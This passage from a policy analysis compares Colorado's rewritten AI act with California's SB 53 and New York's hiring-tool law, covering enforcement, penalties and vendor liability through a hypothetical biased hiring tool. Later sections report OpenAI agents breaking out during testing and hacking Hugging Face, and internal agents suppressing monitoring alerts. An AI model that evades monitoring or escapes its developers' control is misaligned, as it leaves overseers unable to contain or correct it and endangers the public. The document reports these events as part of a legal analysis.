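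Suppose a proper review takes half an hour. If all 900 rejected applicants asked for one, the retailer would need 450 hours, about eleven weeks of one person's time. It could fairly argue that this is too much for a round of shop jobs. If 20 people asked, the reviews would take ten hours, and a large retailer would have no excuse for refusing.

In practice, far fewer than 900 people would ask. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims on the federal marketplace. Insurers overturned 44% of the denials that patients appealed. Job applicants may behave differently, but they have less money at stake in any one decision and are usually busy applying elsewhere.

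If 1% of the retailer's rejected applicants asked for a review, that would be nine people, perhaps five women and four men. If the reviewer reversed all nine decisions, the retailer would interview 69 men and 40 women, and the ratio of women to men would rise from 0.54 to 0.58. Individual review can't close a gap between groups unless nearly everyone uses it, or unless a reviewer who sees several similar cases examines the tool.

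A review may also come too late for a job applicant. The applicant may wait 30 days for her disclosure, and once she requested a review, the August draft gave the retailer up to 45 days to finish it. By then someone else will probably have the job. The draft required a company to suspend the adverse outcome where possible, which makes sense for an eviction, but a retailer can't keep a vacancy open for 900 people.

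The August draft set strict standards for the reviewer. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Managers couldn't steer the result or punish a reversal, and the reviewer couldn't use an automated decision tool to help. But one of the draft's examples allowed a much weaker review. In it, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till, and the tool rejects her application. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal without any substantive review of the evidence.

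That example is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence, unless the credit score is the only evidence that matters. The same review would be useless at the retailer, because the reviewer would find that the tool was marking down career breaks as its designers intended and send another rejection. Elsewhere the draft required more when an applicant's request suggested that the tool had considered the wrong factors. Under that provision, a woman who writes that her gap was maternity leave would probably get a real review, but one who writes only that the decision seems unfair might get just the limited check in the store-card example.

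### What each act would find

The table shows how the two acts would address the gap in the retailer's interviews. The last column includes the draft rules where the act itself has no provision.

| Stage | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sells the tool | Must document how it evaluated the tool for discrimination | Must disclose known limitations and risks |
| Retailer uses it | Yearly impact assessment and review for discrimination | No testing duty |
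| Retailer notices the gap | Report to the attorney general within 90 days, if the tool has discriminated unlawfully | No report |
| Applicant gets a rejection | Reasons, correction, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | The tool's role, with reasons and scores under the drafts; correction; human review if commercially reasonable |
| False fact in one applicant's file | She may find and correct it | She may find and correct it, with more detailed rules to help her |
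| Tool ranks women lower and nobody suspects | The yearly review should find it, if done properly | Probably stays hidden |

Complying with the 2026 act is not a defence to a claim under the state's older anti-discrimination law, but a person has to suspect discrimination before bringing one. The new act requires the retailer to keep compliance records for three years, but these can consist of notices and version numbers, with no information about anyone's sex.

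The disclosures could still expose the gap indirectly. If several hundred women receive letters that mention a break in employment, one of them may show hers to a lawyer who recognises the pattern. The lawyer could then demand the retailer's data in a lawsuit. The rule that companies must give specific reasons therefore matters beyond the individual applicant, because a lawyer could not recognise the pattern from a letter that said only "we used an automated ranking".

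### Illinois and California

Illinois addresses the same problem through its civil rights law. HB 3773 bans discriminatory effects, requires notice, and bars employers from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected group. If the retailer ran the same round in Illinois, the gap itself could put it in breach, regardless of intent. Colorado's new act lacks this ban on discriminatory effects, but HB 3773 requires few of the disclosures that Colorado does, and it doesn't require the retailer to test the tool or explain a rejection.

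California has two sets of rules. One comes from the Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules and applied existing law to automated tools in October 2025. Employers and others covered by the rules must keep data from these tools for four years. A court or agency may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. The rules don't require testing, but they give employers a practical reason to do it, because a careful test would help an employer's defence and the lack of one could hurt it.

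The state's privacy agency wrote the other set of rules. Businesses must give notice before they use a covered tool, explain it on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. In hiring, a business can refuse the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to do the job, and if the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A retailer that relies on this exception needs some evidence that its tool doesn't discriminate, so the privacy rules also encourage it to count outcomes by group.

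California's privacy rules apply to fewer tools than Colorado's act. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) points out that California covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and asked Colorado to tighten its threshold. If a recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has authority to depart from it, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's act probably does. A Californian retailer can thus avoid the privacy rules by putting a person in charge of the decision, which would be a good result if people reliably noticed a tool's mistakes.

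### Do people correct the tool?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates included white and non-white people with equal qualifications, and some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time.

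The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, and the bias concerned race. But professionals can be careless too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters each assess 44 CVs with AI tools of different quality. Recruiters with the better tool put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker one, apparently because they trusted their tool more. So a vendor that improves its product may make the person checking it less useful.

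People do better when they have information that the tool lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show them wrong risk scores for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

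That study supports the Colorado rule that reviewers must look at primary evidence. It is less reassuring about the store-card example, where the reviewer looks at little besides the tool. It also doesn't suggest that a reviewer would spot the gap between men and women. A reviewer may notice that a wrong score doesn't fit one family's file, but a score of 58 looks consistent with a woman's two years out of work.

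More overriding isn't necessarily better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test increased how long new employees stayed by about 15%, and managers who more often overrode its recommendations hired people who left sooner. The managers may have had private information, but on average they didn't use it well. The August draft stated that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review, but this evidence suggests that it shows only that the reviewer was willing to disagree.

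In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He warned that the policies can make flawed tools seem acceptable. His warning is a little too strong for Colorado, where the reviewer gets involved after a complaint and has to consider the applicant's own evidence. A company could also make the review more likely to work, with little effort, by having the reviewer assess the application before seeing the tool's score. The act requires reviewers to have access to information about the output, but doesn't require them to look at it first.

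### Fifty years of notices in credit

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. A lender that turns down an applicant must generally notify her within thirty days, and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Colorado's model is similar, so a creditor's federal notice can also satisfy the state act if it includes what the act requires.

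The credit system shows that correcting errors can be worthwhile. In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission described a study of 1,001 consumers who reviewed their credit reports with an expert's help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error. After they disputed the errors, 13% of the whole group saw their credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. Ordinary people who receive a notice don't have that help, so the study measures what correction can achieve with an expert more than what notices achieve alone.

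Notices have been much less useful for finding discrimination. By 1990, lenders had been giving reasons for well over a decade, but each rejected borrower saw only her own. The evidence of a racial gap came from records of every applicant's race and sex, which federal law had begun requiring mortgage lenders to report. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston combined these records with further details of about 3,000 applications. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell, Browne and colleagues, 1996) found that lenders had rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Differences in finances and property accounted for more than half of the gap, but about eight percentage points remained unexplained.

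Other economists challenged the study's data and method, and it didn't prove that any given refusal was unlawful. But nobody could have had that debate using the notices, since each might have given a true reason, such as "insufficient income" or "length of employment".

In 2019, a software developer complained publicly that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, and other couples told similar stories. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the companies' poor explanations and customer service. The couples had suspected discrimination only because they lived together and knew each other's finances. On the regulator's account they were mistaken, and it took the full data to settle the question. The retailer's applicants have never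 met, so they can't make even the unreliable comparison the couples made.

### The argument over the rewrite

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) complains that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". It adds that the remaining rights are limited, that many likely users of these tools are exempt, and that nobody can sue a company for violating the act. The retailer case strongly supports the first complaint, because the new act drops every provision of the 2024 act that might have revealed the gap and has no equivalent. The exemptions matter less here, since those for insurers and hospitals don't extend to hiring.

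Defenders of the rewrite have several answers, one of which is cost. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, some industry groups argued that the 2024 act would fall hardest on small businesses without the resources for a governance programme. This argument was weaker for deployers, because the act already excused many small ones from the programme and the assessment. It was stronger for small vendors, which had no equivalent exemption, and for medium-sized employers. But the new act also imposes costs on them. The retailer may well spend more on writing 900 specific rejection letters than on counting its interviews by sex once a year.

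Defenders can also point out that discrimination is still illegal. They would say that the 2024 act mostly added paperwork to that rule, and that a company could have done a superficial assessment and then relied on the presumption of care to defend itself. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) accept that companies remain subject to existing Colorado law. But that law has the same problem as the notices. It gives the rejected women a claim but no reason to think they have one, and the federal retreat from collecting data about applicants will make such a reason harder to find.

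The best argument for the rewrite is that the old standard of "reasonable care" was vague. Companies had to guess how much testing was enough, and two honest employers with the same ratio might have reached opposite conclusions about whether to report it. Under the new act, a company can list what it has to send, to whom and by when. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that dropping the prescribed controls may make discrimination lawsuits less predictable, since a company can no longer point to a statutory programme as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

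Colorado could have removed most of the vagueness and kept the part that finds hidden gaps. It could have required employers above a certain size to calculate selection rates by sex and race once a year and keep the results for the attorney general. That rule would be shorter than the August draft's instructions about letters. New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit with ratios of these rates. Employers would object that recording a ratio of 0.54 gives future plaintiffs evidence, and some might respond by quietly moving a few interviews from men to women. These are real drawbacks, but without such a calculation, the retailer can send 900 accurate letters, correct every false fact and review every complaint, and next year's tool will still select men at nearly twice the rate of women.

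## How violations are found and punished

If the Denver retailer never puts up a notice about its ranking tool, it breaks Colorado's act for all 1,000 applicants, and probably none of them will realise, because they weren't expecting a notice. If OpenAI took down its safety framework, journalists and rival companies would notice within days. The difficulty with a frontier law is punishing violations, because the state has to prove that a company broke its own rules, and the fine is tiny even if it does.

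### Who can notice

Under SB 53, a developer that promised in its framework to have two outside laboratories test its model but used only one would be fairly easy to catch if its model report was honest, since anyone could compare the report with the framework. If the report falsely claimed that two laboratories had tested the model, someone who knew the claim was false would have to come forward, such as an employee or the laboratory that never finished its tests.

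In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order against the company. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage her colleagues from reporting, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about what covered employees have reported.

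Outsiders can report a critical safety incident too. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public, although it is required to review only those from developers. Hugging Face could have used this channel in July to report the break-in, which it knew about before OpenAI did. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

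Deployers publish much less. A job applicant can't tell whether an employer has no ranking tool or is hiding one. The employer itself may believe it has nothing to disclose. In Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026), Cody Barela, a Denver technology lawyer, predicts that some makers of recruiting tools will try to escape some of the obligations by saying their products merely organise information. An employer that accepts this from its vendor will give no notice, so its applicants won't know there is anything to complain about.

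Colorado's act doesn't require deployers to register or file anything with the state, and it contains no whistleblower protection of its own. The attorney general can investigate on his own initiative but would have to guess which deployers to examine. In California, by contrast, one lawyer could read every frontier developer's framework in a couple of weeks.

### What a violation costs

A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so $1 million is about 80 seconds of its revenue, or 0.00025% of the year's total.

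The act has no rule for counting violations. If a developer released three models without the tests it had promised, the state would presumably count three violations and could seek $3 million. Penalties for ten violations could reach $10 million, which is less than Alphabet's revenue for 15 minutes.

Smaller frontier developers may not face this penalty, because the penalty clause names only a "large frontier developer". The attorney general might still sue a smaller one under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice and carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

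New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed set penalties ten times as high. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be about $12 billion.

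American fines are too small to do much to deter these companies by themselves. A finding that a developer lied about safety might deter them, because customers, investors and other plaintiffs could use it in their own lawsuits. This is a guess, since no court has yet tested the idea under a frontier AI law.

Colorado's maximum is smaller for each violation and can be far larger in total. Counsel Stack's copy of the state's consumer protection act sets a penalty of up to $20,000 and treats each affected consumer or transaction as a separate violation. The retailer that gave 1,000 applicants no notice therefore faces a maximum of:

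1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million

If the chain also sent none of the 900 rejected applicants the required explanation, the state could argue for another 900 violations and $18 million more. The limit rises to $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person, so a few dozen older applicants would increase the total further. For a chain with $200 million in annual sales, $20 million is a tenth of a year's revenue.

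These maximums are recent. An older version of the clause, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018), set a maximum of $2,000 per violation and $500,000 for any related series. Under that version, the same 1,000 missing notices would have cost the retailer at most $500,000, a fortieth of the present figure.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
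| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, counted for each consumer; $50,000 if the person is elderly |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The city | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

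A judge would almost certainly order much less than $20 million over a missing link on a careers page. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) could not estimate penalty revenue because the number of cases is uncertain and the possible penalties vary widely. Still, the threat of a $20 million penalty gives the attorney general strong leverage in negotiating a settlement, if he ever finds out about the missing notices.

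### Sixty days to fix it

Colorado's sixty-day cure period starts when the retailer receives a notice of violation from the attorney general, and the provision expires on 1 January 2030. SB 53 has no cure period.

Published summaries disagree about what the attorney general can do in the meantime. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's client alert *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the cure period applies only to civil penalties, so the state could seek an injunction at once. The fiscal note, written before the bill passed, describes a similar rule. The Colorado General Assembly's signed act instead requires the notice before "any enforcement action" whenever a cure seems possible.

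It's not obvious what would count as a cure here. The retailer can put the notice on its website for the next hiring round and send the 900 explanations late, but it can't give people advance notice of a decision it made in March. The attorney general could reasonably call the missing explanations curable and the missing notices incurable, or accept a promise to comply next time.

He can skip the sixty-day cure period if the retailer broke the act knowingly or repeatedly, and the meaning of "repeatedly" could be heavily disputed. If a web designer accidentally deletes the notice and nobody notices for a month, the retailer has in one sense made a single mistake. But under the consumer protection act, each consumer counts separately, so the state could argue that the retailer repeated the violation 1,000 times. Crenshaw asked for a rule that only systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated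 errors, count as "knowing" and "repeated". That seems sensible, because if each consumer counts as a repeat, almost no hiring round would be small enough to qualify for a cure period.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* notes that the cure period replaces the defences in the 2024 act. This change favours companies that wait. To use the old defence, a company had to find and fix the violation itself. Now it can wait until the attorney general writes, then avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within sixty days.

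The attorney general's department also plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, according to a cover letter quoted by Crenshaw. Crenshaw rightly objects that this promise doesn't bind anyone later. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has filed, how many cure periods he has offered and how many companies failed to use them, which will at least let the legislature see how he applies the policy.

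### Two-fifths of a lawyer

The $46,190 provided with Colorado's act funds rulemaking, not enforcement. According to the fiscal note, it pays for two-fifths of a full-time assistant attorney general position to write the rules in the 2026–27 budget year, with no extra staff after that. The attorney general's department will handle complaints with its existing staff, alongside its other consumer-protection work.

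According to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026), the first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, but it was lowered after the department provided new information.

If there are 2,000 deployers, which is probably an underestimate, and checking each company's website, application form and sample letters takes two hours, one round of checks would take 4,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for two people. The fiscal note assumes that developers and deployers "will abide by the law", which is a normal assumption in a budget document but leaves nobody to check whether they do.

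Colorado has no enforcement record yet because its act hasn't taken effect, but New York City has had a comparable law in effect for more than three years.

### New York City's empty web pages

Local Law 144 bars New York City employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer may keep using a tool after publishing a ratio of 0.54.

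The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use without an audit counts as a new violation. An employer that broke the rule every day for a year could in theory owe $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

In early 2024, about half a year after the city began enforcing the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the postings. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the tools (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

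The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some had no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this further, so that a score generally counts only if it is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides the human conclusion. An employer could avoid the law by saying that its recruiters weighed several factors equally. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

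Employers also had little reason to publish a poor ratio, because it would give future plaintiffs evidence, while not publishing it risked only a small, unlikely fine.

The study covers the law's first months, and employers may have needed more time to comply. But a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, also found problems with the city's enforcement. The city department responsible for enforcement had relied on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools in roughly two years. When the comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

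The system depends on complaints but received only two in two years, a terrible result in a city with millions of workers. This is much better evidence than the web survey, because the auditors found so many likely violations in a sample of 32 that exempt employers alone can't explain the low number of complaints.

Colorado's law should do better in some ways. Its rules presume that a score matters if someone looked at it, so employers will have a harder time exempting themselves, and the possible fine is far larger. Employers must also send rejected applicants a letter, which will prompt some complaints that a link on a website would not. But a company that ignores the law entirely won't send letters, so Colorado's attorney general would need to look for such companies himself. The comptroller's review of 32 websites shows that a competent search can find violations.

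### The first accusation under SB 53

Frontier laws, by contrast, have drawn close outside scrutiny but no known penalties. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as having "high" cyber capability under its own framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or against its operators' wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

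OpenAI told Fortune that its framework was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models with both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model in question lacked this ability, and said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

The enforcement design partly worked in this episode. A small nonprofit compared two public documents and made a specific accusation within days, without help from inside the company. Student investigators in New York couldn't do that when they found nothing posted. But the company had written the rule and afterwards explained what it meant. A court wouldn't have to accept that explanation. It could read the framework as an ordinary reader would, or interpret unclear wording against the company.

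There was no sign by early December 2026 that California had collected a penalty from anybody under SB 53.

### California sues OpenAI, mostly without SB 53

California took OpenAI to court on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already opened an investigation and served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. The subpoena forces OpenAI to hand over information that no published framework contains, but Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that a subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

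The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. Bonta's office also accuses the company of leaving detailed questions unanswered (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

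The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully, because the unfair competition law lets it base a claim on violations of other statutes. But according to Reuters and the Associated Press, the main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests its models and endangered the public.

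There are several likely reasons for this choice. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a fine, but Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Deception is also easier to prove under the older unfair competition law, because the state generally doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anybody, while SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Finally, neither of the older claims depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which let the emergency office conclude that the break-in needed no report.

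The penalties could also be larger. The $2,500 penalty is per violation, and courts may count each misleading leaflet or advertisement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. SB 53 expressly leaves such remedies in place.

These older laws have a weakness that SB 53 was meant to avoid. They don't specify which safeguards a laboratory needs to avoid being "unfair" or a nuisance, so a judge will have to decide afterwards, with expert witnesses on both sides. Public nuisance claims have had mixed results in California. Cities and counties there used them to get $305 million from former makers of lead paint, but a trial judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021. Bonta also has to explain how a break-in that ended within two and a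 half days still threatens the public. He partly does so by citing what he says are 80 known incidents.

One of his other examples might fit SB 53 better than the break-in does. According to the Associated Press, he said OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That could fall under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, because the agents weren't being tested. Judging whether they were deceptive and whether the risk rose would require records that the public hasn't seen.

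Florida, like California, has tried using existing law. Tom's Hardware reports that the state's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. Orders like that, if judges grant them, will matter far more to the companies than a $1 million fine.

### Discrimination cases without an AI law

Private lawsuits over hiring tools also rely on older law, and the most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California.

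Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and that Workday could be one if employers had handed it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group could be very large.

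Neither order decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The test for letting others join at that stage is lenient, and a judge can split up the group later if its members have too little in common. In early 2026, three years after Mobley sued, the question of discrimination was still far from decided.

Mobley could suspect a pattern because he had encountered the same software at more than 100 companies, but a woman who applies once to the Denver retailer has no pattern to notice. Applicants may therefore sue large vendors before they sue the employers that use the vendors' software. Adam Klein, who represents workers, told Bloomberg Government that notices alone are unlikely to protect people much. But he expects that enough information will eventually accumulate for "a reckoning", and Colorado's letters could supply some of it.

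States can also bring discrimination cases under older laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this counted against Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and never tested its models for unequal effects. Earnest didn't admit wrongdoing.

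Massachusetts has no equivalent of Colorado's act, but it reached its settlement with Earnest under its general consumer-protection law and existing lending law. The settlement also required Earnest to adopt written policies, oversight and regular fair-lending tests for its models. Colorado's 2024 act would have required similar measures of every deployer, whereas Earnest had to adopt them only after Massachusetts had investigated it.

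### Who pays when the vendor's tool ranks women lower

Suppose one of the women in Denver finds out, and she and the others sue for sex discrimination under Colorado law. The retailer filled 20 jobs from its 100 interviews and hired the men and women it interviewed at the same rate, so 13 jobs went to men and 7 to women. Women were half of the applicants, so they would have expected about ten jobs if the tool had treated them equally.

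The women have therefore lost about three jobs between them. If each was worth $50,000 in lost pay, the total is $150,000. Nobody can say which three women would have got the jobs, so a court might divide the money. Among all 465 women who got no interview, that would come to about $320 each. Few people would go to court alone for $320. (The women would get more if they could prove that the retailer or the vendor had meant to discriminate, but nobody did.)

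The maximum penalty for the missing notices is $20 million, which could be more than 100 times the compensation for the harm the tool did. This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets a maximum penalty against estimated compensation, and the losers in a discrimination case often have to pay the winners' lawyers as well. Still, a retailer that considered only these amounts would put its effort into the notices.

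Colorado's 2026 act requires the court to divide responsibility between the vendor and the retailer according to relative fault. The vendor chose to mark people down for career breaks and never compared men's and women's scores, while the retailer had the applicants' data and never counted the results. If the court put 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the retailer, the vendor would pay $90,000 and the retailer $60,000.

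The vendor might first object that it can't be liable because it never employed or rejected anyone. Under the act, a developer "may be held liable" in a state discrimination case over a decision that its tool materially influenced. The vendor could reply that this provision only divides up existing liability, and the act refers several times to violations of "existing law". But the provision would have little effect if vendors could avoid liability whenever they weren't the employer, so the women have the better argument.

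The division of liability changes if the retailer misused the tool, because the act makes a developer liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. Suppose the vendor had sold the tool only for ranking forklift drivers, for whom recent practice matters, and the retailer used it to choose shop managers. The vendor would owe nothing under this provision, and the retailer would face the whole claim. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe intended uses narrowly, and retailers should read that description before they buy.

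Suppose instead that the vendor goes bankrupt before it pays its $90,000. If the two companies were jointly and severally liable, the women could collect the full $150,000 from the retailer, which would then have to try to recover the vendor's share. The act doesn't create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", which leaves the matter to Colorado's other statutes. Goodwin goes further than this wording when it tells clients that the act rules out such liability. The other statutes mostly limit each defendant to its own share in injury cases, so the women may well lose the $90,000, but they could still argue that the retailer owes it.

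### The ban on indemnity

Before 2027, the two companies could have decided in their contract who would pay. Software vendors often require customers to indemnify them, which means covering any claim that arises from using the product. Under such a clause, the retailer would have had to reimburse the vendor's $90,000. A national chain with more bargaining power might have got the opposite clause and recovered its $60,000 from the vendor.

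The new act voids both clauses to the extent that they cover a company's own acts or omissions in a state discrimination case, so the vendor bears the $90,000 and the retailer the $60,000. The act makes an exception for misuse. If the retailer used the forklift tool on shop managers, and the vendor had supplied the documents the act requires, the vendor can still enforce the retailer's promise to cover the claim.

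The ban deals with damages under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes. It doesn't mention the attorney general's penalties for missing notices, and it doesn't cover federal discrimination claims. Some summaries make it sound broader, including one by Shook, Hardy & Bacon that describes it as covering liability for violations of "the law". If the women also sued under Title VII, the old indemnity might still cover those claims. Either company can also buy insurance against its share. An insurer might ask how the tool was tested before setting a price, which would be useful, or it might charge everyone the same.

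Goodwin thinks these rules could push companies to test their tools, because a company that can show it was careful will get a smaller share of the blame. The argument is stronger for vendors. Suppose each customer's use of the tool has a one-in-50 chance of leading to a successful suit like this one. The vendor's expected cost is $90,000 ÷ 50 = $1,800 per customer, or $360,000 for 200 customers. That would pay for a serious test of the tool, and the vendor would need only one test for all 200.

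The retailer's expected cost is only $60,000 ÷ 50 = $1,200. Counting its interviews by sex would cost less than that, so on these numbers it should still count them. But a retailer that counts, finds 0.54 and keeps using the tool is in a much worse position, because a court would give it more of the blame and might ask about intent. A cautious lawyer could advise it either to count and be ready to replace the tool, or not to count. The act leaves that choice to the retailer, and the one-in-50 chance falls further if nobody counts.

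## Where the duty should fall

Several organisations usually contribute to the harm an AI product does, so a legislature has to decide which of them to regulate. Some scholars would put most new duties on the companies that build the largest models. Civil-rights and consumer groups want duties on the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Others would add neither, because laws on discrimination, fraud and negligence already apply to AI.

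### The case for binding developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the most worrying properties of a frontier model, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise during training. Customers would have little ability to detect these properties and might themselves be the victims. A rule telling customers to use a model carefully makes little sense if the model could blackmail them.

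The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group whose work led to SB 53, made a similar argument in its 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Developers know far more about their models' risks than anyone else does, so the group recommended requiring them to disclose more and protecting employees who speak out.

The duty should stay with developers, even though they don't know everything their models can do. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its own agents. The working group accepted that developers can't fully understand the risks alone, so it also recommended outside assessments and incident reporting. But only the developer can test a model before release or let an outsider do it, so its incomplete knowledge is a reason to require it to let outsiders test its models.

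Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI applications within a country, but thinks the development of frontier models around the world is much harder to verify. That is a serious problem for an international treaty. It matters less for SB 53, because California can subpoena a company within its reach and protect employees who report a danger, although it can do neither with a laboratory in Beijing.

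Supporters of placing the duty on developers also argue that some harms are irreversible. A company can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But most leading American models run on the company's own servers, and the company can switch off access within hours if something goes wrong. That weakens the argument for acting before release, though switching off access wouldn't eliminate a pathogen someone had already made with the model's help.

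Some dangers also arise before a developer has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm poorly, so a foreign government steals it and uses it to train its own model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. In both cases, the developer would have been the only party that a law on deployers could regulate.

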